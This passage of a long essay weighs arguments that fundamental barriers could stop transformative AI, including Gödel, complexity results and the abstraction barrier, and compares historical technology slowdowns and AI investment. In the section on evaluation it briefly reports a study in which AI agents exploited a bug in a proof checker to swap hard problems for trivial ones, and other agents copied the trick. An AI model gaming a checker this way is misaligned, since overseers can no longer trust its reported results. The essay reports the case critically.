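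Showing that something is possible also doesn't show how fast it will happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that this makes it likely to rise rapidly far beyond that level. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population, in which the population reached infinity in 2026.

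The brain provides a test for any supposed barrier. An argument that would rule out brains as well as machines must be wrong, because brains exist. A sound argument has to identify something brains have that people can't put into a machine.

### Models of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, although they agree that the mind is entirely physical. In their view, computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being. They accept that a computer might be able to simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state. But a brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and nobody can measure all their states.

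They add that human behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases can be a poor guide to what happens in one case over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly every player eventually loses almost everything while the group's average rises. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is unpredictable in far more complicated ways. A system trained on past behaviour may therefore fail in new situations, even if it did well in training.

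The demand for an exact model seems too strong. No two brains have the same arrangement of particles, and a brain keeps working when its temperature changes slightly, so intelligence can't depend on every detail. Landgrebe and Smith note that drugs and illness can impair thought by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that some details matter, but an emulation could include those and leave out the rest. AI also doesn't need to model a brain if a different design can do the same work.

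The argument from unpredictability fails because it would rule out human intelligence. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, with no guarantee that what they have learned will still apply.

Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss high benchmark scores, with some justification. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the answers had been in their training data. Memorized answers can't explain how AI helped settle open problems in mathematics in 2026. But mathematics has explicit rules, and Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is about open-ended situations that lack them. An AI system working successfully in an ordinary job for months would be stronger evidence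 against that claim.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which opposes the argument, quotes his version of it. The steps are:

1. Every machine is a physical version of a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them.
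2. For any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system can't prove.
3. People can see that this statement is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Gödel constructed the statement so that it amounts to the claim that it has no proof in the system. If the system could prove it, the system would have proved something false. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further. Suppose a formal system contained every method of proof available to people. Since people trust their own methods, they would conclude that the system was sound and that its Gödel statement was therefore true. But the system can't prove that statement, so it didn't contain every human method.

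People can see that the statement is true if the system is consistent, but a machine can prove that too. The argument needs people to see that the statement is true outright, and for that they would have to know that the system is consistent. A system that captured all human reasoning would be very complicated, and it might well contain a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel-style limits to language models, concedes that the same limits hold for human reasoning if it too is a finite formal system.

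Even if Penrose were right, AI could still be possible. He believes the brain is physical and uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. As Chalmers replied, engineers might then build devices that use the same processes. The barrier would apply to ordinary computers but not to every artificial system. The barrier would also have little economic effect, since almost no jobs require proving Gödel statements.

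The proofs of 2026 count against the idea that deep mathematics requires a kind of insight that machines lack, but they don't refute Lucas's narrower argument. His argument is about statements that a formal system can't prove, and anything the proof checker Lean accepts is provable in one. A mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is not evidence of what AI can do alone. Genewein and colleagues also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them with proofs in Lean.

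### Learning from human behaviour

A newer argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is intractable if the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could solve large cases. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-like AI is intractable. They conclude that any system people build in the near future will be at best a decoy.

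They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of human behaviour under ideal conditions. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a set length, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's choice in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of suitable ones and *ε* is a small margin. If 10 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. Because this standard is so low, a proof that nobody could meet it would be remarkable.

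The proof shows that a method for finding such programs would also solve a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. The problem starts with a stream of examples labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. A successful learning method would make this easy, because one could apply it to the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance.

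Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The examples in the intractable problem can follow almost any pattern, but the engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well without solving the intractable problem, because it could still fail on the other examples. If the engineer's method must instead work on every possible pattern, the proof is valid, but it only shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

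Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers can do. If the examples were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the proof would imply that no computer could feasibly learn to classify them, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also imply that a computer couldn't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Learning succeeds in these cases because the data have structure and the method has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. Human behaviour has structure too, as when a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

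A defender of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including some, such as encryption algorithms, whose results are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the examples can include the intermediate steps, which may make the algorithm much easier to learn.

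*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result about what general intelligence could mean. Suppose an AI performs 99 tasks perfectly and always fails the hundredth. If a test can be any mixture of these tasks, it could contain only the hundredth, and the AI would score zero. A person who always fails one task would also score zero on a test of that task alone. Any claim that general intelligence is possible or impossible must therefore specify which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

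Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is feasible to learn, and researchers may never find a suitable inductive bias. The theorem also covers only learning from examples of what people do, not reinforcement learning.

Searching for mathematical proofs is also believed to be intractable in general, but in 2026 AI found proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, yet computers play far better than people by using good approximations. To rule out transformative AI in this way, someone would have to show that the work it must do is hard even to approximate.

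### The abstraction barrier

AI that learns from what people have written may be confined to concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus.

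The idea draws on *The Abstraction Fallacy*, in which Lerchner (2026) argues that computation can't produce consciousness. The voltages in a chip count as symbols only because someone has decided what they stand for. The same sequence of voltages could represent a melody or a list of share prices. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a conscious being to first form concepts from experience and assign symbols to them. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that the paper's target is machine consciousness, and Lerchner expects that highly capable AI could exist as a tool without feelings. *The Abstraction Fallacy* therefore gives little support to a limit on what AI can do.

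The claim about ability also assumes that a system without experience can't form useful new concepts. A 2023 experiment by Schut and colleagues, described in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), is evidence against this. They found concepts new to human players in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Lerchner might deny that AlphaZero had concepts in the full sense, since it had no experience to base them on. But people could still learn them from the program, which is enough to count against a claim about ability.

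Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could test its ideas millions of times in simulation. A new concept in physics or biology has to be tested in experiments, which can take months or years. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that the barrier might slow AI's improvement to the pace of empirical science. Systems that learn from sensors and experiments might avoid the limit on concepts altogether.

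The thought experiment about Newton also makes an unfair comparison, because no individual in 1600 could have worked out general relativity from books either. The theory took three centuries of instruments, observations and argument among many people. A fairer test would give the model all of these too.

Genewein and colleagues discuss progress beyond human level, and suggest that the barrier could keep a single AI at about the level of a typical person. That might be enough for transformative AI, because AI could pass Karnofsky's test by doing most existing jobs, and few of those require fundamentally new concepts. An AI that had to do all the work of scientists might need new concepts more often, though existing ones may be enough for much of that work too. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that new technology comes largely from recombining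 existing components, principles and practices.

The proofs of 2026 leave the question open, because a proof can solve an old problem using only old concepts. If these proofs did so, recombining old concepts was enough to settle even the Riemann hypothesis. If they also contain useful new concepts, they are direct evidence against the barrier. Mathematicians will be able to judge whether they do as they work through the proofs.

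### The evaluation problem

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a system's work, and Genewein and colleagues warn that progress may stall once that work is too good for people to score. There are no human answers to compare with superhuman ones, and expert judges may be unable to understand the work or may take too long to assess it. If developers rely on an automatic scorer instead, a capable system may get high scores without doing the task.

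In one study, a group of AI agents attended a simulated conference and had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. When the agents began to struggle, one of them discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

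One possible solution is to have AI write and mark new tests, for example by making systems compete against each other. Another is to set open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, where success is hard to fake. But discoveries are rare, so developers would have to wait a long time to learn whether a change had helped. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

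Much of this problem arises only after AI has become transformative. People already know how to judge the work of accountants, programmers and lawyers, so they can judge AI that does the same work, though this may be expensive. Long projects are an exception, because it can take years to find out whether a research programme or a business strategy was good, even when a person chose it. METR's finding that AI is weaker at tasks of this kind suggests that the evaluation problem may already be slowing some forms of progress.

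The mathematical results fit this pattern. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found, so superhuman work is easy to score. One would therefore expect AI to pass human experts early in mathematics, and success there is weak evidence about fields without a checker. A checker also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether someone has translated the original question into code correctly.

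### One method or every method

Even if correct, most of these arguments would block only one way of building AI. Penrose's applies to ordinary computers, van Rooij and colleagues' to learning from examples of human behaviour, and the abstraction barrier to training on human text. Developers who met such a limit could try another way. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that present methods won't reach human level without additions, such as the ability to keep learning during use. Many researchers are working on such additions, which Genewein and colleagues think may be enough, though they don't rule out the need for a completely different approach.

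AI research has already met a mathematical limit of this kind. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks called perceptrons could not compute certain functions. For example, a single-layer perceptron can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proofs were correct, but networks with more layers can easily make this distinction, and all of today's leading models have many layers.

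A barrier to every method would be much harder to establish. A proof would have to rule out designs that nobody has thought of yet without also ruling out the brain. If it exempted the brain because of some physical feature, engineers could try to reproduce that feature. The remaining possibility is that a workable design exists but is too hard to find, which was one of the ways Bostrom's completion conjecture could fail. Evolution found one design, but it had hundreds of millions of years and perhaps a great deal of luck.

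Researchers might not recognise a fundamental barrier if they reached one. According to Genewein and colleagues, for many problems there may be no way to know whether a good approximate solution exists except to find it and run it. Decades of failure could then mean either that there is a barrier or that nobody has tried the right method. Chalmers noted that the pioneers of each approach to AI were optimistic, often for good reasons, and were then disappointed. The evidence for a barrier would be stronger if several unrelated approaches, such as brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, all stalled at the same level, though even that could have a more ordinary cause, such as a shortage of compute.

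Success is much easier to recognise than a fundamental barrier, because a single working system would show that there had been no barrier below its level. This is a problem for the claim that effort will continue until it meets one, since nobody may be able to tell when that has happened. Companies would have to decide whether to keep funding the work without knowing what had stopped them, and they could give up while a workable method could still be found.

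## Historical cases of technologies whose progress slowed

Funders of earlier technologies also had to decide whether to keep paying when progress slowed, and they rarely knew why it had slowed. Some gave up on work that later succeeded, while others paid for decades as each advance became more expensive. The questions for each case are what slowed, whether funding continued, whether a fundamental barrier or poor returns ended the effort, and what, if anything, restarted it.

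### Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years, and chipmakers kept close to that pace, known as Moore's law, for decades. People have often predicted its end, many of them with good reasons. Around 1980, for example, engineers expected optical lithography, which prints circuits with light, to fail for features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre. Later engineers used shorter wavelengths and better lenses to print features more than 20 times smaller.

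One benefit of smaller transistors ended around 2005. Until then, shrinking them had also raised a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second, without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions, voltage and current, it switches twice as fast but uses a quarter of the power and takes up a quarter of the area, so the power used per square millimetre stays the same. By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off.

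The clock speed of Intel's Pentium processors rose from 60 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version and turned to chips with several processors. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 gigahertz. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years, they would run at several thousand gigahertz.

The leakage comes closer to a fundamental barrier than anything in the other cases, because it follows from the physics of that kind of transistor. Chipmakers kept improving their chips anyway, since customers still wanted more transistors and the extra ones could be used to do many calculations at once. This did little for tasks that have to run one step at a time, but it helped neural networks a lot because their calculations are easy to divide among many small processors. The long growth in compute per dollar that Genewein and colleagues describe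 therefore continued after one of its main sources had stopped contributing.

Chipmakers paid more and more to keep up the pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

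Bloom and colleagues used a constant growth rate of 35% a year from 1971, which corresponds to doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so it also reflects spending on equipment. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate hadn't changed, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

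The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, which suggests that much of its later research had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, they found an eightfold fall, compared with 26-fold on a broader measure. The estimate also depends on how much work researchers duplicate. If doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more ideas, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in one alternative, the 18-fold increase in effort counts as only about a ninefold increase, and the fall in productivity is also about ninefold.

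Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling meant adding 32 million times as many transistors as the first, and it is unsurprising that this took more people. Each effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. Which measure is better depends on what the extra transistors are worth. If each doubling brings roughly the same benefit, as scaling laws suggest for AI, percentage growth is the right measure and returns have fallen steeply.

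Chip density grew about five times as fast as chipmakers' research effort, whereas AI's algorithmic efficiency has grown only about as fast as its research inputs. Chipmakers therefore sustained Moore's law for more than four decades by increasing their effort about 7% a year, which a growing industry could fund. AI developers have been roughly tripling their research effort each year, and no industry could do that for nearly as long.

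Research productivity has also fallen in other fields. Research on better corn and soybean seeds rose more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, yet yields kept growing at only about 1.5% a year. Cotton was an exception, as its research productivity rose slightly if the measure included work on protecting crops. A later study by Böeing and Hünermund, cited by the science and technology blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

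### AI's funding collapses

AI research has lost much of its funding twice. Nobody has reliable worldwide totals for either period, so estimates of the declines have to rely on particular programmes.

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Funders were disappointed by the results and cut their support. In 1966, a US government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The government, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation, ended nearly all its funding for it. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the main science funding body in 1973, after which AI research survived at only a few universities. In the mid-1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA, under pressure from Congress to fund only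 work with a clear military use, ended a speech-recognition programme worth about $3 million a year.

AI research had a severe bottleneck that Lighthill took for something like a fundamental barrier. Programs of the time solved small puzzles by searching through the possible moves, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, a six-step problem has a million possible solutions and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. Lighthill was right about those programs, but later ones learned which options were worth considering. Computers were also far too slow. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that they were still millions of times too weak for intelligence, and no grant could have bought that much more computing power.

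The researchers who remained developed expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Around 1980 one began checking customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and soon saved the company millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a national project to build intelligent computers. Britain responded with a programme of about £350 million, and DARPA expanded its spending. Funding had recovered within about six to eight years of the cuts, partly because governments feared competition from Japan.

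The second collapse began in 1987. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Many ran on specialised computers. The market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed when cheaper general-purpose computers became as fast. New managers at DARPA cut its AI spending. By the end of 1993, about 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired. Japan's project had ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

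Some work continued under other names, such as machine learning. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks from Bell Labs to read handwritten cheques, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute paid for a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Large investments in neural networks followed, about 25 years after the second collapse began.

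Poor returns ended the effort both times, and each time a little surviving research was enough to restart it. This supports the version of the continued-effort argument that gives no date. It also supports Bostrom's point that general advances can make a neglected technology easier to develop, since Hinton's students used chips that gamers had paid for and data from photographs that people had posted online.

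The next recovery might get less help from outside AI. AI companies are now the main customers for advanced chips, so a collapse in their funding would remove much of the money for developing better ones.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, Ford promised to have a fully driverless car in commercial ride services by 2021. Prototypes could already handle ordinary traffic. Most of their remaining mistakes came from unusual situations, such as roadworks or a police officer directing traffic. Each of these situations is rare, so fixing the mistakes in one only slightly reduces the total number of mistakes.

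Many companies left the race to develop driverless cars. Uber sold its driverless-car division in 2020, and Lyft did the same in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Apple abandoned its car project in 2024. General Motors (GM) had invested more than $10 billion in its subsidiary Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Cruise stopped its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Mathews (2024) recalls that GM's executives said for more than a year that they remained committed to Cruise, then suddenly stopped funding its robotaxis. Tesla was then the only carmaker still in the race.

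Public statements of commitment are evidently a poor guide to when a company will quit. GM's reasons for quitting also count against Vinge's claim that competition forces everyone to continue, because being behind made GM less willing to spend. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that the company cited the time and money it would need to expand and the growing competition in the market.

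Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept going. Its parent company, Alphabet, paid for most of its early work, and outside investors have since contributed heavily. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It operates in 15 US cities. In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now book a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

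Measures of Waymo's growth disagree. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has collected Waymo's official figures, which rose from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. In November Waymo was still reporting "over half a million", but its cars were driving about 50% further each week than in the spring. Data from California's regulator help explain the difference. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Per week, however, that is only 8% above the peak in April, and nearly half of the miles its cars drove between July and September were without a passenger. Remote staff had to help the cars about four times per hundred rides.

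Unusual situations are still a problem for self-driving cars. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into another closed construction area. The next day, one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state then barred Waymo from its freeways until the company can show that its cars respond properly. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere but still operates on other roads.

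Driverless cars arrived, but late and on a small scale. Uber's services handled about 270 million trips a week worldwide in late 2025, including deliveries, more than 500 times Waymo's official figure. No fundamental barrier stopped the companies that left the field, and one patient funder was enough to keep the technology going.

Alphabet could afford to be that funder. The division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of Alphabet's operating income of $40.6 billion. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter, most of it for AI, was $51.4 billion, more than its entire operating income. A company can sustain a loss like Waymo's for many years, but it would find it much harder to keep funding AI through a long period of disappointing results.

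### Supersonic passenger flight

Airlines gave up supersonic flight even though the technology worked. The American SR-71 spy plane flew at more than three times the speed of sound in the 1960s, and the British-French Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976. Airliners today fly at about 85% of the speed of sound, little faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958.

Physics made supersonic flight expensive but not impossible. A supersonic aircraft creates shock waves, which add drag. At its cruising speed, Concorde produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so its engines had to push more than twice as hard for each tonne of weight. It carried only about 100 passengers and used several times as much fuel per passenger. The shock waves also reached the ground as a loud boom. In 1973, the United States banned civil supersonic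 flight over land, which ruled out many of the most valuable routes. Oil prices also rose sharply that year.

Governments kept paying for supersonic airliners longer than private investors would have. British and French taxpayers covered most of Concorde's development, which cost many times the original estimate. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's competing aircraft in 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France operated the aircraft regularly, with 14 between them.

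A Concorde crash in 2000 killed 113 people, air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001, and maintenance was becoming more expensive. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. In 2025, a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom exceeded the speed of sound, and President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land. Boom still has to show that enough passengers will pay for such flights.

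Concorde worked as designed, but for most travellers, saving a few hours was not worth the price. AI could fail Karnofsky's test, which includes cost, in a similar way if it learned to do most jobs but remained more expensive than human workers. But Concorde used about as much fuel at the end of its career as at the beginning, whereas Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI task to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI system that is ten times too expensive would not stay that way for long.

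### Drug discovery

Drug companies have kept funding research through a much longer decline in its productivity. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

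Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline from 1970. Research effort rose ninefold while the number of approvals changed little, so research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007. It then partly recovered, reaching a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014. Because a count of drugs ignores how important each one is, they also looked at deaths. The years of life saved by improvements in cancer survival peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per thousand people, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s, although researchers were publishing more on cancer than ever.

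Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have also become more cautious and have tended to add requirements after each scandal. Meanwhile, chemists became able to make and test far more compounds, and the cost of reading DNA collapsed. These advances sped up the early stages, but companies still had to test whether a drug worked in people. Clinical trials take years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail.

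Investment in drug research continued because a patent lets a company charge a high price and a successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year. Drug approvals have risen since about 2010, partly because genetics has helped researchers choose better targets and partly because companies have turned to cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often accept smaller trials.

Drug discovery therefore supports the premise that people keep working while the potential reward is large enough. But the extra work may achieve little, since decades of growing effort produced a roughly constant flow of new drugs. Slow experiments could hold back AI research in the same way.

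### Limits of historical analogy

A forecaster who accepts that progress usually resumes still has to estimate how long it will take. The waits in these cases varied widely, and the dates are approximate because people disagree about when each slowdown began:

| Technology | Start of the slowdown | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI, first collapse | About 1974 | 6–8 years |
| AI, second collapse | 1987 | About 25 years |
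| Processor clock speed | About 2005 | No recovery, but parallel chips soon replaced it |
| Driverless cars | About 2018 | About 5 years, for one company |
| Supersonic passenger flight | 1970s | No recovery so far |
| Drug discovery | About 1950 | About 60 years, and only partial |

These cases can't show how likely AI is to recover from a slowdown, because they are famous examples picked by hand. People tend to remember technologies they still use and forget abandoned ones, such as bubble memory, a form of data storage that most companies dropped in the early 1980s, and the superconducting computer that IBM gave up in 1983. A fairer test would list technologies when they slowed, before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many recovered. The cases also overlap, since better chips helped both AI and driverless cars, and they leave out technologies that governments held back on ethical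 or safety grounds.

Fisher and Severini use history to argue against claims that transformative AI is inevitable. Such claims usually extend a past trend. The historian Henry Adams did the same when he derived a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Forecasts of levelling off have failed too. Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's accelerating curves, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that the two sides disagree about how to read history, and that technical expertise can't settle the matter.

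They add that anyone who is certain of transformative AI must show that technology will continue to improve exponentially. The continued-effort argument depends on a weaker claim, at least when it doesn't include a date.

Fisher and Severini also cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, and suggest that AI progress may soon slow. But falling research productivity doesn't directly imply slower progress. Under Moore's law, chips kept improving at a steady rate for as long as companies paid the rising cost of research.

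AI's potential value did not stop funders from leaving in 1974 and 1987. Machines able to do all human work would have been enormously valuable then too, but funders had stopped believing that success was close enough to pay for. People still commonly expect AI to fare better than supersonic flight because it would have customers in every industry, whereas only a small number of travellers would pay to fly supersonic. Today's AI also already earns substantial revenue, which gives companies a reason to continue that the researchers of 1974 couldn't offer.

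AI might also differ by helping with its own research. The research effort behind Moore's law had to rise 18-fold even though engineers have long used computers to design and test new processors. But people still had to decide what to build and find ways to manufacture it, and AI could eventually take over those tasks as well. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its rate of progress, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the effect may already be larger than it was for chips. However, that estimate covers about a year at a single company, compared with 43 years of an entire industry for chips.

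## Evidence from AI investment, revenue and debt

Unlike the funders who gave up on AI in 1974 and 1987, today's are still increasing their spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier:

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Plan for all of 2026 |
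|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |

The four companies' plans add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October only because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The companies gave no figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet and Microsoft also expect increases, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total.

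Spending doesn't yet show the slowdown in compute investment that Epoch AI expected in 2025, but some of the extra money buys no extra compute. Amazon's total includes more than $27 billion spent outside its cloud business. Memory chips and other data-centre inputs have also become more expensive, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

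Spending growth may slow in 2027. The four companies and Oracle spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports projections of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Growth would fall from about 100% in 2026 to 25% in 2027 and zero after that. If compute per dollar keeps rising 1.5-fold a year, a constant budget would buy 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2027, compared with 27 times as much if the budget doubled every year. But analysts have repeatedly had to raise their forecasts, as the economist Jason Furman points out in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), so the flat years may simply reflect their caution.

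### Cash and debt

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. In 2024, the five biggest spenders used about half of the cash from their operations for capital expenditure. Over the latest four quarters they used 95%, according to Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*. New borrowing paid for about 9% of their capital expenditure in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports projections that their capital expenditure for the whole of 2026 will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

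Free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its running costs and capital expenditure, has fallen accordingly. Fitzgerald's four companies had $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

The companies have also promised to spend much more. In its November 2026 report on financial stability, the Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion of commitments that seven large technology companies don't record as debt, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. More than $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started yet. The rest consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Cape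 Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies.

These contracts make it harder to stop investing quickly. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of future leases and other obligations, together more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. If its managers decided that AI was a bad investment, the company would still owe much of that money over the following years. The amount depends on the contracts' terms, and lenders have begun to examine when large customers can reduce or cancel their commitments.

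Other debt belongs to separate companies, each set up for a single project. 许's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese account of Van Nieuwerburgh's research, describes Meta's Hyperion data centre, which carries $27 billion of debt on assets worth about $30 billion. Meta owns only a minority of the venture, so the debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet. Meta rents the site through five consecutive four-year leases and can leave when one ends, but it may then have to pay out on a guarantee of the site's value. Projects of this general kind have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold about half of it.

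### The debt squeeze of 2026

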